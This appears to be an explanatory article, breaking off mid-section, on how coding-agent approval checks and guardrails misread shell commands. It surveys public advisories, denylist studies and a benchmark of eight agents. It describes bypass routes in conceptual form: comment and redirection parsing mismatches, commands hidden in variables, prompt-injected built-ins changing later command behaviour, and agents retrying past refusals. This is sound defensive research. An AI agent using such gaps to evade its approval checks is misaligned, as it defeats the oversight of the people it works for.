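# Mismatches between guardrail checkers and the components that enforce them

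## Rules, checkers and enforcers

A guardrail is a component around an AI model that allows, blocks or changes inputs, outputs or actions according to rules. Some guardrails screen the text that enters or leaves a chatbot. Others sit between an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) and its tools, such as an email account, a payment service or a command line. Often, one program checks whether a request complies with the rules and another carries it out. A mismatch arises when the two programs interpret the request or the rule differently, so that the action carried out is not the one the guardrail approved. Engineers encountered the same fault in network monitors in the 1990s and in web servers in the 2000s, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

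### One request through a guarded agent

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant that sends email and moves money for its user under three rules. The assistant must not email personal information to anyone not on an approved list, must not send any one recipient more than a fixed sum per day, and must send nothing further once the user revokes access.

Suppose the operator sets the daily cap at 100 euros. That rule, as its author stated it, is the specification. It may be written in a settings file, a policy language or plain prose. The user asks the assistant to pay a supplier 60 euros. The language model cannot move money itself, so it produces a tool call, a structured request that names the payment tool, the recipient and the amount. The checker reads this call, looks up what the supplier has already received that day, and decides whether the specification permits 60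 euros more. It can return "allow" or "deny", or it can escalate by passing the decision to a person. The enforcer makes the answer take effect. Here it might be a proxy, a relay for payment traffic that either forwards the call or drops it. The executor is the program that acts on the call, in this case the payment service's software, which debits the account.

NIST, the US standards agency, calls the checker a policy decision point and the enforcer a policy enforcement point. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 primary sources, argues that the decision should be made when the agent calls a tool, rather than by giving the agent a broad credential at the start and relying on it from then on. Security engineers have long used the term "complete mediation" for checking every attempted access at the point of use.

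One program can have several of these roles. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes allow, ask and deny rules that the Claude Code program both evaluates and enforces. Prompt instructions can change what the model attempts, but not what the program permits. Shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) can also be subject to a second enforcer. A guide from the University of Vermont explains that Claude Code's sandbox, a set of operating-system limits on what a process can reach, covers shell commands and every program they start. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces those limits whatever the command does. The sandbox does not cover Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files, so the permission rules must control that access. In a text filter, by contrast, the guarded model is the executor, because it ultimately acts on the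 text.

### The agreement condition

A guardrail's checker and executor agree, in the sense that matters for safety, when the following holds:

*For every input s and system state σ, if the checker returns "allow", then every effect of executing s in σ is one that the specification permits.*

In symbols, with C for the checker's decision, E for the set of effects and P for the set of permitted effects:

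C(s, σ) = allow ⇒ E(s, σ) ⊆ P

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) formalises the same idea for the approval checks on coding agents. It counts a violation when a checker allows a command that is observed to have a prohibited effect. Effects are the programs the command launches and the lasting changes it makes to files, so a string that looks alarming but does nothing when it runs cannot count as a violation.

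The condition includes the state σ because the same input can have different effects at different times. In Li's setting, σ consists of the agent's working folder, the files outside that folder and the environment variables that the command inherits. In the payment example, σ must include the running total. A transfer of 60 euros complies with the cap in the morning but breaks it in the afternoon if the supplier has received 50 euros in between, even though the tool call is identical.

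A breach of the condition is an over-allow, in which the checker permits something whose actual effect the specification forbids. An over-block is the opposite error, in which the checker refuses something the specification permits, or refers it to a person. The condition covers only over-allows. A checker that denies everything never returns "allow", so the "if" clause never applies and the condition holds for every input, even though the assistant can't make any payments or send any emails. Ray calls a gate sound if it never lets a violation through, transparent if it never blocks or alters a compliant action, and effective if it is both. A gate that refuses everything is therefore sound but not transparent. Ray's statistical safety certificate allows for this case, since a gate can sometimes earn the certificate only by blocking every action.

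A low rate of over-allows means little without a second figure. Ray uses the probability that the gate alters an action, given that the action was compliant. Li uses the share of harmless read-only commands that a checker escalates. Escalation is not an over-allow, because the checker has permitted nothing, but it takes someone's attention, and that person may also misread the request and approve it. Ray proves no separate theorem about escalation, and treats it like an automatic rewrite of the action only by assuming that the person never approves a violation.

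Ray proves that a deterministic gate with accurate facts can be both sound and transparent for exactly those rules that some finite sequence of actions can break and whose state the gate's memory can track. The daily cap and the rule about revoked access both qualify. A rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation does not, because a confirmation could still come after any finite wait, and the gate has to decide before the money leaves.

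The rule about personal information requires a component to judge whether an email contains any, and that component will sometimes be wrong. Once it makes the best use of the information it has, the operator can reduce missed violations only by accepting more false blocks. Some missed violations are therefore errors of judgement that would remain even if every program in the chain divided the text the same way.

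### How programs read text

Parsing turns a string of characters into a structure. A calculator that works strictly from left to right parses 2 + 3 × 4 as (2 + 3) × 4 and displays 20, while one that gives multiplication priority displays 14. Neither calculator is broken, but they derive different structures from the same string. Such a difference between two programs is called a parser differential.

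Many checkers compare the input with a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings, instead of fully parsing it. The pattern "four digits, hyphen, two digits, hyphen, two digits" matches 2026-12-05. It also matches 2026-99-99, because it specifies only where the digits and hyphens go, not which months and days are valid.

A canonical form is one agreed representation to which a program converts all equivalent inputs before any check. IETF's *RFC 9112*, the 2022 standard for version 1.1 of HTTP, the protocol between web browsers and servers, contains a harmless example. HTTP accepts three ways of marking the end of a line in content, but the MIME email standard accepts only one, so a gateway between them ought to convert every line ending to the email form. This conversion invalidates any checksum computed over the original text. A check and a conversion have to happen in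 the right order, and the later component has to receive the converted version.

A tokenizer splits text into the units that a language model processes. One tokenizer might split "unhappiness" into "un", "happi" and "ness", while another produces "unh" and "appiness". A guard model (a separate classifier or language model that judges text for another model) may have a different tokenizer from the model it protects. The two models then process the same text as different sequences of units.

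### Three sources of disagreement

The components may read the *input* differently. If a tool call gives the amount as "1.500", a checker with English number conventions reads one and a half euros, well under the cap, while payment software with German conventions reads fifteen hundred. The result is an over-allow, even though the rule is clear and both programs receive the same characters. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, treats parser differentials as one of two patterns common to input-handling bugs. The other is insufficient recognition, where the checking logic is too weak to confirm what the program assumes about its input, as with the date pattern that accepts a ninety-ninth month.

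The components may interpret the *rule* differently. "Per day" could mean a calendar day in the operator's time zone, a calendar day in the bank's, or any 24-hour period. Ray's version of the cap avoids this ambiguity by having a trusted clock assign each transfer to a day. Claude Code has two rule systems with opposite conventions. In the permission system, deny rules always take precedence over allow rules, according to Anthropic's documentation. In the sandbox's file settings, an entry that allows reading overrides one that denies it, according to the University of Vermont guide. Each layer works as documented, but an administrator who applies one layer's convention to the other will get the opposite of what they intended.

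This sort of error can also arise when a policy is translated from prose. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks an agent's tool calls against policies written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and its proofs guarantee that the monitor follows the formal policy. But a language-model tool drafted the formal policy from a natural-language one, people corrected the draft by hand, and the proofs do not catch mistakes or omissions from either step.

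The components may also receive different inputs. Even a checker that parses correctly and applies the right rule cannot check an action that never reaches it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) maps this problem for agents by listing 15 paths by which an agent's decision can reach the outside world and eight system designs, which range from no control, through gateways in front of the agent software, to enforcement in the kernel. An action counts as checked if it crosses an enforcement point, prevented if an outside mechanism such as a network filter blocks it, and bypassed if neither happens.

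A gateway receives tool requests in full detail, but only those sent through it, and agent software can bypass it by starting tool servers on the same machine or opening network connections directly. Monitoring in the kernel records nearly every action of the agent's processes, but not the content of the messages. By Toyoda and colleagues' analysis, five of the 15 paths escape every design without kernel monitoring, including a background process that keeps running after the tool call that started it has returned. Their test runs confirmed the predictions for the four paths they covered, and the results for the other 11 are inferred from the designs. "Checked" here means only that an action passed through a checkpoint, not that the decision made there was right.

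Timing can cause the same kind of mismatch. If the supplier's running total changes between the check and the payment, the checker and executor have worked from different states. *LEANGUARD* rules out both dangers by assumption. Its guarantee holds only if a component reports the environment faithfully and every consequential tool call passes through the monitor.

A badly chosen rule can cause harm without any mismatch. If the operator typed 100 euros and should have typed 10, the checker, the enforcer and the payment software can all agree and the company still loses money. The agreement condition holds because it only requires the effects to match the specification. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a system that evaluates agents' tools against declarative rules, similarly notes that although its rules always give the same answer for the same input, the answer may be wrong and the policy incomplete.

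It is not always clear whether a checker has failed or its rule was badly chosen. One of Li's categories covers rules that allow a program by name because people normally use it to inspect files, although some of its options also write them. The checker and the shell split the command into the same words. Whether the resulting file change is an over-allow or just the result of a bad rule depends on what the rule's author specified. If the specification is "nothing may change", the checker has failed to apply it. If the specification is only the list of names, the checker has applied it correctly and the list is at fault. Li settles this by scoring every product against one reference policy about effects, and by separately reporting the product modes that permit such actions by documented default. That seems right, since people who put an agent in read-only mode presumably care more about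 their files than about program names.

### The problem before AI

*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, by Ptacek and Newsham (January 1998), examined network intrusion detection systems, which copied the traffic on a network, reconstructed the conversations between machines, and searched them for signs of attack. To do this, a monitor had to predict how the receiving machine would handle each packet, the small unit in which networks carry data, but often it could not. Operating systems differed in whether they accepted packets with wrong checksums. A machine that had run out of memory also dropped packets it would otherwise have processed, and the monitor could not easily detect this.

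Ptacek and Newsham named the two resulting errors. In insertion, the monitor accepts a packet that the receiving machine rejects, so its reconstruction contains extra data. In evasion, the monitor rejects a packet that the receiving machine accepts, so its reconstruction is missing data. They tested four of the most popular commercial systems and found all of them vulnerable to both. Their account already includes two of the sources of disagreement. Operating systems read the input differently, and the monitor never receives the state of the distant machine's memory.

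They also distinguished two ways a system can fail, a distinction that still matters in guardrail design. A system that fails open stops protecting when it breaks down, while one that fails closed leaves everything blocked. A monitor that only copies traffic can only fail open. A good firewall fails closed, so it over-blocks when it breaks down.

MITRE's *CWE-435*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, uses the 1998 paper as its example of components that work correctly alone but fail when combined. The entry says that such weaknesses appear under-studied and that fault can be hard to assign, particularly where no standard exists or where common practice departs from one.

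Similar mismatches affect web servers. On 6 June 2005, Segal announced work by Linhart, Klein and colleagues on HTTP request smuggling in *A new whitepaper by Watchfire*. A request to a website often passes through intermediate machines, such as a cache that stores copies of pages or a firewall that screens for attacks. An intermediary and the web server may split the same stream of characters into requests at different points. A request can then reach the server without the firewall having treated it as a request. Segal's announcement lists corrupted caches and stolen login credentials among the consequences.

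The language-theoretic security programme later produced a more general theory. In December 2011, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues proposed in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* that a program's valid inputs be treated as a formal language and its input-handling code as a recogniser for that language. On this view, a filter built from regular expressions is often the wrong kind of recogniser. Regular expressions cannot validate structures that nest to any depth, as brackets do, so they are inadequate for a database language such as SQL, however carefully the patterns are written.

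Their second principle, which applies directly to guardrails, is that when components pass data to one another as strings, security depends on their parsers performing equivalent computations. Parsers for digital certificates, which websites use to prove their identity, have failed to meet this requirement. When a certificate contained several names, one widely used library returned only the first, while two browsers accepted others. Engineers cannot always establish equivalence by analysis. An algorithm can decide whether two grammars define the same language if the grammars are regular, or if they are deterministic context-free grammars, which allow nesting of a sufficiently unambiguous kind. Beyond these classes the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it in every case. People can still compare two parsers on particular inputs, as in differential testing, but agreement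 on those inputs does not prove agreement on the rest. Sassaman and colleagues advise keeping the language that components exchange as simple as the task allows.

That advice runs against Postel's Law, a habit of internet engineering that tells programmers to be strict in what they send and liberal in what they accept. Liberal acceptance lets imperfect programs work together, but different programs interpret the same malformed message differently. The IETF, which maintains the HTTP standard, has since become stricter. *RFC 9112* adds requirements on how recipients parse requests, expressly to make smuggling less effective. In one part of the message format, though, it again tolerates stray spaces that an earlier version had ruled out, because the stricter rule broke existing software.

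## Shell commands and the approval checks on coding agents

A Unix shell takes a typed line, such as `npm test`, and starts the programs that the line names. It accepts many ways of writing the same instruction. Coding agents, which write and test software for a developer, do much of their work through the shell. The language model writes a command to list some files or run a test suite, and the shell runs it, often with the developer's own access to the machine.

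Few developers want to read every shell command, so agent makers put an approval check in front of the shell. The check has to catch ordinary mistakes and cope with prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a file or web page and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Anyone who can plant such text can influence which commands the agent proposes.

### From proposed line to running program

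Suppose the model proposes `npm test && git status`, which runs a project's tests and, if they pass, reports which files have changed. The checker splits the line at `&&` into two commands and compares each with three lists. The denylist contains commands that must not run, the allowlist contains those that may run without approval, and the ask list contains those that need a person's approval. A command on none of the lists usually needs approval too.

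Claude Code's checker goes through the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules. The first match decides the outcome, even if a later rule is more specific. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a line contains several simple commands, a deny or ask rule takes effect if it matches any of them. The line runs without a prompt only if every command is either allowed by a rule or in a built-in set of read-only commands.

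The order varies between agents. Docker, a company that makes software for isolating programs, has an agent with the same three lists, but Docker's *Permissions* gives the order as deny, allow, ask. If a developer allows all `git` commands but adds an ask rule for `git push`, Claude Code prompts before each push. With the same two rules, Docker's agent matches the allow rule first and runs the push without asking.

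If the answer is "allow", the agent passes the line to a shell. It passes the original string, not the pieces that the checker examined. Li calls this arrangement a parse-then-shell gate and writes the decision on a string s as

δ(s) = rules(parse(s))

where δ(s) is allow, ask or deny. The rules apply to parse(s), but the shell receives s and parses it again in its own way. All eight coding agents in Li's study worked like this in the modes that Li tested. Seven of them start a new shell for the purpose, and the eighth, Roo Code, sends the line to the shell in its own terminal.

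Anthropic's rules refer to "any" and "every" command in a line, so they depend on the checker splitting the line correctly. If the checker splits a line into two commands but the shell splits it into three, no deny rule can match the third, and the allow test is easier to pass because it covers fewer commands.

Bash, the usual shell on Linux, processes a line in several steps before running a command. It first divides the line into words and operators, using quotation marks to decide which spaces belong inside a word, and discards comments. It then replaces variables with their values and nested commands with their output, may split the results into words again, and expands wildcards into the names of matching files. Next, it removes the quotation marks and sets up redirections, which send a program's output to a file. Finally, it looks up the first word, which may name a program on disk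 or a built-in, a command that is part of the shell itself.

The command `wc -l $REPORT` counts the lines in the file named by the variable REPORT. If REPORT holds "sales.csv", `wc` receives one file name. If it holds "sales 2026.csv", Bash splits the value at the space, and `wc` looks for two files, "sales" and "2026.csv". A filter that reads the command's text can determine which program will run, but not which files it will open, unless the filter also has the variable's value and applies Bash's splitting rules. Commands with different text can also do the same thing. `ls Reports` and `ls "Reports"` list the same folder because Bash removes the quotation marks before starting `ls`, but a filter that compares characters treats them as different commands.

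Checkers therefore imitate some of the shell's work. Claude Code ignores certain wrappers, so a rule for `npm test` also covers `timeout 30 npm test`, which runs the same tests with a time limit. This partial conversion to canonical form can remove too little, so the checker asks the user for approval needlessly, or too much, so it approves a different command from the one the shell runs.

Anthropic handles some of this uncertainty by making deny and ask rules match more broadly than allow rules. When a command begins by setting a variable for the program it starts, a deny or ask rule matches whatever the variable is, but an allow rule matches only if the variable is on a short list of known safe ones. Claude Code also checks the target of a redirection against its file rules, so permission to run a program doesn't by itself give permission to save the output to a file. Both choices make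 errors more likely to result in an extra prompt.

### The public record

Li counted 171 public security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass these approval checks. Of these, 58 concern ten mainstream agents, including Claude Code, Cursor, Roo Code and Mistral Vibe. The other 113 concern OpenClaw, an open-source agent with the same kind of shell check.

OpenClaw thus accounts for two thirds of the total. That may reflect how many people examined it and how readily its maintainers published notices, as well as how many flaws it had. The 58, or three to four a month, are probably a better guide to the field. Neither figure shows how many people the flaws affected or how many attacks occurred.

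When someone answers an approval request with "allow always", OpenClaw stores the command so that it can run again without another request. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw* (2026), advisory GHSA-9q2p-vc84-2rwm, the code that decided what to store did not follow the shell's rules for comments. The shell ran only the part of the line before the comment, but OpenClaw analysed the whole line and could store the part that never ran as a separate trusted command.

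This over-allow is unusual because nothing forbidden needs to happen when the line first runs. The misreading adds an entry to the allowlist, which a later request can use. OpenClaw's developers changed the analysis on 7 March 2026 so that it stops where the shell stops, and released the fix the next day in version 2026.3.7. Ordinary chains of commands still work after the change. GitLab's *GHSA-5f9p-f3w2-fwch* (2026), from a week earlier, records another parsing mismatch in OpenClaw. In the test version of its Mac app, a chain of commands could pass the allowlist under certain settings.

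Stored approvals deserve attention because a mistake in one can affect later commands. When a user approves a compound command for future use, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five rules per command. Anthropic offers the "don't ask again" option only in prompts that can show the user everything it would permit.

Roo Code had the opposite problem with comments. VulnCheck's *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Parser Word-Boundary Mismatch* describes a checker that treated part of a line as a comment when Bash did not. The checker ignored that part and approved the line because the rest was a permitted command. Bash then ran a second command that the user had denied. Both this advisory and GitHub's classify the flaw as CWE-436, "Interpretation Conflict", in the MITRE catalogue of weaknesses.

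Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and users can let the agent run commands from an allowlist without asking. NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that before version 2.3 certain shell built-ins could run without being on the allowlist or approved by the user. Some of those built-ins change environment variables, the settings that programs read when they start. An attacker could use prompt injection to change one of these variables and so alter how a trusted command later behaved.

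Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents and so has an interest in the matter, describes the same flaw more fully. Cursor's checker looked for programs on disk, so it missed shell built-ins even when the allowlist was empty, the strictest setting. The user might later see an accurate prompt for a harmless-looking command and approve it, with no way of knowing that an earlier command they never saw had changed what it would do. In terms of the agreement condition, the checker had the right string s but the wrong state σ.

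The security firm Pillar Security reported the flaw in August 2025, according to Docker, and it was fixed in January 2026. NVD published its entry on 14 January. Cursor now requires approval for anything its parser can't classify. Anthropic documents similar fallbacks for Claude Code, which asks for approval before running commands that it can't fully parse, that are longer than 10,000 characters, or that set certain special shell variables.

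Asking for approval when in doubt is a sound rule, but it works only if the checker detects the doubtful cases. In the two cases that became public in October 2026, the parser returned a well-formed but wrong result. Cornelißen (2026) reported on both in the German trade press, in *Coding-Agenten*. Mistral Vibe, the coding agent of the French company Mistral, splits a command with a general-purpose parser that never runs anything. An attacker could place a second command inside the value of a variable, where the parser treated it as plain text and so found only one command, which was permitted. Bash expanded the value while running the line and executed the hidden command too. Mistral fixed this in version 2.25.4, released on 12 September 2026, about a month before the advisory.

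The October advisory on Roo Code concerns how the agent removes redirections from a command before checking the rest against the allowlist. Its regular expression removed too much, so the remaining text appeared to begin with a permitted command. Bash received the original line, divided it differently, and ran something else. The flaw affects only users who have turned on automatic approval of commands, but for them a file in a downloaded project could be enough to trigger it.

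This flaw has no fix. Roo Code's developers released their last version, 3.54.0, on 15 May 2026 and archived the project the next day. The extension still installs and runs, and Cornelißen advises users to move to a maintained tool. The comment flaw that VulnCheck describes also affects version 3.54.0.

Similar errors had appeared a year earlier. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58370* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records that Roo Code mishandled some forms of Bash variable expansion, so that an additional command could run alongside the intended one. Version 3.26.0 fixed the flaw. In the same month, OSV's *Claude Code rg vulnerability does not protect against approval prompt bypass* (2025) reported a parsing error that let an untrusted command run without Claude Code's confirmation prompt, which was fixed through automatic updates. The problem persisted, as the Mistral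 Vibe and Roo Code flaws of 2026 show. Each fix makes the checker's imitation of Bash more accurate in one respect, but Bash has many features to imitate. Designs that start programs directly, without a shell, avoid the need to imitate Bash.

### Rules that name commands

Version 3.26.0 of Roo Code also fixed a flaw that better parsing would not have caught. Checkmarx's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an OS Command* describes how Roo Code's default allowlist included a common command for installing software packages, which also runs any installation scripts the project supplies. If a user had turned on automatic approval and opened a malicious project, Roo Code could run the attacker's code. As with the file-inspection programs in Li's study, the allowlist was meant to permit only harmless effects but approved a command by name.

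Denylists have the same weakness in reverse. Someone who wants to prevent file deletion lists the commands that come to mind for deleting files. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, studied how often such lists leave something out. To set aside flaws in the checkers, they assumed that every rule matches exactly as documented.

Their formal treatment separates deny rules from operations, which a denylist's author tends to conflate. A deny rule r is a test on a command c and its arguments a. Its result, r(c, a), is true or false and depends only on how the command looks. An operation o is a change to the state of the machine, such as "the file notes.txt no longer exists". A command performs the operation if running it takes the machine from a state s to the state o(s). Two commands that look nothing alike can perform the same operation.

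A denylist L *blocks* an operation, in Chen and Lin's sense, if at least one command that performs it matches a rule in L. It *fully blocks* the operation if every such command on the machine matches a rule, and *incompletely blocks* it if some match and others don't. An operation with no matching commands doesn't count against the list, since the list's author presumably didn't object to it. The definition is relative to a particular machine, so installing a new program can make a complete list incomplete.

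The study covers seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions, and changing ownership. Chen and Lin left out network access, which would have required simulated servers. They also left out running code as a separate operation because it has no single visible effect on the file system.

The ShellSieve system has a language model read a command's documentation and propose operations that the command might perform. The system then tests each proposal by running the command in a sandbox. To test for reading, it puts a unique marker in a file, runs the command on that file, and checks whether the marker appears in the output. To test for a change of permissions, it gives the file one set of permissions and requests a different one, so that a command that does nothing can't pass. Warnings and error codes don't affect the verdict, since a command can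 produce them and still print the file. If a proposal fails, the language model receives the error messages and may try to correct it, for a limited number of rounds.

Chen and Lin ran the commands instead of having a second language model judge the proposals, because the second model could make the same mistakes as the first. ShellSieve runs both the commands on a denylist and the other commands on the machine. If an unlisted command performs an operation that a listed one also performs, the denylist is incomplete.

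They applied the system to 1,709 denylists from GitHub, containing 13,332 rules. (One passage in their introduction gives the number of lists as 1,731.) Between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of the lists blocked some operations only partly. The share of incomplete lists was above 44.4 percent at every level of project popularity and above 46.2 percent for every agent.

Claude Code has an auto mode in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. It also has a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code, and calls to those programs must go to the classifier even if the user's allowlist would let them through. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a standard program with the same ability, and reported the omission to Anthropic.

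The study gives two reasons for the gaps. People who write the lists overlook little-known commands, and they deliberately leave out commands that developers need for ordinary work but that can also do what the list is meant to prevent. A longer list would solve the first problem, but the average list in the study has about eight rules and would need an average of 217 more commands to be complete. For the second problem, a longer list would only replace over-allows with over-blocks.

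The 69.0 to 98.6 percent range depends on what each list was meant to block, which is less certain than what the commands do. The finding that a given command performs a given operation is solid, because the sandbox shows it happening. But Chen and Lin had no practical way to interview the people who wrote the lists, so they inferred each list's purpose from the operations that its forbidden commands can perform. They argue that people will normally list at least one command for anything they want to stop, and will keep their lists short to avoid getting in the way of their own work. ShellSieve also probably misses some gaps, since it tests only what the language model proposes and considers only single commands acting on files.

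Inferring a list's purpose from its rules is reasonable when six rules all concern the same kind of secret file, but less convincing when a rule bans a whole programming language's interpreter. An interpreter can do almost anything to a file, so the study assumes the ban was meant to prevent several different operations, and marks the list as incomplete if other commands can perform them. The person who wrote the rule may have had a much narrower purpose. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but only a very large error in the inferred purposes would change the finding that most lists are incomplete.

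### The case for keeping the lists

Vendors seldom claim that allow and deny lists can withstand an attacker. According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Cursor's *Agent Security* calls its approval modes, including the allowlist, "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". Docker describes its agent's restricted mode as defence in depth and refers users who need real isolation to its sandbox.

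On this view an incomplete list is still useful, because most of what it has to stop is accidental. Chen and Lin assume an adversary who knows the denylist and can dictate the agent's commands. It is realistic to assume the adversary knows the list, since many projects publish it with their code, and such an adversary needs only one gap. But an agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake will most likely use the ordinary delete command, which is also the first one that a list's author thinks of. Chen and Lin's measure counts a command that nobody uses the same as one that agents use every hour, so it can't show what share of accidents a list would prevent.

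The argument from accidents has a limit, though, because an agent that meets a refusal often looks for another way to finish its task, with no ill intent on anyone's part. Cursor notes in *Run Modes* that its agent can try another approach after the classifier blocks a call. A denylist that covers only the usual form of a command may then stop the first attempt and miss the second. The value of denylists depends more on how often this happens than on how many commands they omit, so the frequency would be worth measuring.

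Allowlists have a different purpose, which is to reduce the number of approval prompts. Docker argues against relying on them but grants that nobody wants to keep approving the same harmless command. With fewer prompts, users may also answer the remaining ones better. Chen and Lin cite a figure from Anthropic that users accept 93 percent of approval requests, and conclude that the ask list has largely turned into a second allowlist. The figure is consistent with that conclusion, but users would also accept 93 percent of requests if they read every one carefully and 93 percent were harmless.

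According to Docker, Pillar Security concluded from the Cursor flaw that the industry should abandon allowlists and let agents run any command inside an isolated environment. Isolation can prevent many of the effects that lists miss, because the operating system can block access to a file however the command is written. But the agent needs access to the project it is working on, and a sandbox that lets it write there will let it delete a week's work as readily as a temporary file. Docker acknowledges that its own sandboxes give the agent access to the project folder on the user's machine by default, and that they don't prevent injected commands from running.

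Most current products combine approval checks with a sandbox. In the mode Cursor has recommended by default since May 2026, commands on the allowlist run immediately. The agent runs other shell commands in a sandbox where possible, and a classifier reviews calls that can't run there. Cursor warns that the classifier can wrongly allow or block a call. If a command fails because of the sandbox's limits, the agent may retry it outside the sandbox, subject to the classifier's review. Allowlisted commands skip the classifier's review as well as the user prompt. Anthropic advises users to pair a deny rule with a sandbox when a restriction has to hold.

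## The ParseGap experiment on eight coding agents

Each public advisory describes one product's mistake on one kind of input, so advisories can't show how the products compare or how much of the trouble comes from parsing. In November 2026 Li measured both by giving the same inputs to the approval checks of eight coding agents and recording what Bash did with each. The eight agents are Roo Code, Cline, Continue, OpenCode, Google's Gemini CLI, Alibaba's Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

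### One test, step by step

ParseGap, Li's testing program, passes a command string to the vendor's own unmodified checker, because a copy written for the test could contain misreadings that the product doesn't have. It records whether the checker returns allow, ask or deny. Whatever the result, ParseGap separately runs the same string in Bash 5.2 inside an isolated Linux container with no network connection. The project folder in the container returns to the same starting state before every run.

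Three monitors record the effects. The first lists every program that starts. The second compares each of two locations outside the project before and after the run. The third computes a checksum for each file in the project and separates changes to Git's version-control records from changes to ordinary files.

The main policy is read-only. It permits 18 programs for inspecting files, six read-only Git subcommands, and restricted use of two other programs. It forbids making any lasting change to a file or launching any program not on the list. Li translated these entries into each product's settings as closely as the product's syntax allowed.

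An input counts towards the violation rate only if Bash produced at least one forbidden effect when it ran the string. Li calls such inputs active. In the notation of the agreement condition, the active set A and the violation rate are

A = {s : E(s, σ) ⊄ P}

violation rate = |{s ∈ A : δ(s) = allow}| / |A|

Li prepared 4,546 attack inputs and dropped 372 that turned out to be inactive. Counting inactive inputs would penalise one checker for allowing something harmless and credit another for blocking it.

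The remaining 4,174 come from six suites: 33 inputs from published advisories, 405 combinations of Bash syntax, 968 attacks built from templates, 2,685 automatic variations, 55 cases based on the manuals of ordinary programs, and 28 aimed at files in the project. The measure counts only harmful disagreements, so it excludes misreadings that still end in a refusal.

### Where check and effect diverge

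Li sorts violations by the point at which the checker's picture of the command stops matching what happens.

Mismatches at the parse boundary occur when the checker and Bash split a line into different commands or words, and the checker allows the line as a result. The comment and redirection flaws in Roo Code are examples.

At the utility boundary, the checker and Bash agree on the commands and words, but a program does something forbidden with its arguments. A utility is a small standard program, such as the one that lists a folder. This category covers the inspection programs that can also write files and programs with options that start another program. Li also includes variables set at the front of a command and redirections of its output.

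At the confinement boundary, approving a command changes the sandbox. Li defines these cases by comparing two runs from the same starting state. One run uses the limits that the product selects after approving the command, and the other uses the sandbox mode that the user chose. If the forbidden effect occurs only under the product's limits, the approval has removed a protection. One violation can involve two boundaries, as when an approved program writes a file that the sandbox would have protected.

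A perfect parser would fix only the violations at the parse boundary. At the utility boundary, the checker already splits the command line correctly but doesn't know what the program will do with the pieces. That information is in the program's manual rather than in Bash's grammar. At the confinement boundary, the fault lies in what the product does after the decision. An early prototype of ShellPlan, the replacement checker Li proposes, still allowed 32 of the 55 utility cases until Li added specifications of each program's permitted arguments.

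### Results across the eight products

Li traced the failures to 17 root causes, counting variants that follow the same path through a checker as one cause. Seven are parsing errors. Five are gaps in handling arguments, variables and redirections, and two concern the sandbox or a classifier of dangerous commands. One is a fault in rule precedence. The last two are permissive defaults for running an agent unattended, which Li doesn't count as defects.

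The table gives the results under the read-only policy. The first three columns of figures count active inputs that the checker allowed. The last two come from a separate set of everyday commands, described below.

| Product | Advisory inputs allowed (of 33) | Syntax cases allowed (of 405) | Utility cases allowed (of 55) | Read-only commands escalated (of 161) | Other commands over-allowed (of 316) |
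|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | 17 | 226 | 41 | 4 | 12 |
| Cline | 21 | 178 | 44 | 0 | 219 |
| Qwen Code | 21 | 221 | 47 | 3 | 53 |
| Gemini CLI | 10 | 16 | 41 | 6 | 39 |
| OpenCode | 10 | 15 | 41 | 4 | 48 |
| Continue | 2 | 15 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| Mistral Vibe | 4 | 6 | 20 | 28 | 2 |
| Codex CLI | 7 | 12 | 39 | 37 | 2 |

On the replayed advisories, the products' results range from 2 to 21 of 33, or 6.1 to 63.6 percent. All eight products received the same 33 inputs, regardless of which product each advisory concerned, so a high figure doesn't mean that a vendor left its own published flaws open.

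The syntax and utility columns support the claim about parsers. Roo Code, Cline and Qwen Code allowed roughly half of the syntax cases, and the other five agents allowed 4 percent or less. But three of those five, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Codex CLI, allowed 39 to 41 of the utility cases, about as many as Roo Code. Parsing Bash accurately helped these three agents very little when the danger was in a program's own arguments.

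Every product allowed some utility cases, from 9 of 55 for Continue to 47 for Qwen Code. Mistral Vibe has 15 hand-written guardrails for particular programs and also checks file paths, but it still allowed 20. Li attributes this to the fragility of filters that list forbidden arguments. Chen and Lin found a similar weakness in lists of forbidden commands.

Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI also share a parsing defect. Both use tree-sitter-bash, an open-source library that analyses Bash commands, and Li found that it can hide a second command among the arguments of a permitted one. The hidden command therefore never reached Mistral Vibe's denylist and guardrails or Gemini CLI's high-priority deny rules. Comparing the two checkers would not have revealed the defect, because both made the same mistake. Li tested Mistral Vibe 3.1.4, which is later than the September release that fixed a different hidden-command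 flaw.

Li repeated the attack suites under a policy that combines a broad allowlist with a denylist. On the attack templates, Qwen Code's allow rate rose from 43.3 to 87.0 percent and OpenCode's from 9.3 to 36.4 percent. Li kept the set of active inputs defined by the read-only policy, so part of the rise reflects a more permissive policy rather than weaknesses in the checkers.

### Qwen Code and the lost "ask"

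In one of Qwen Code's failures, the checker parsed the command correctly. The shell tool's built-in check detects when one command contains another and returns "ask" so that a person can review the line. Qwen Code then applies the user's own rules, which can override a built-in "ask" but not a built-in "deny". If one of those rules allows the outer command, Qwen Code changes the answer to "allow" without rechecking what the command contains.

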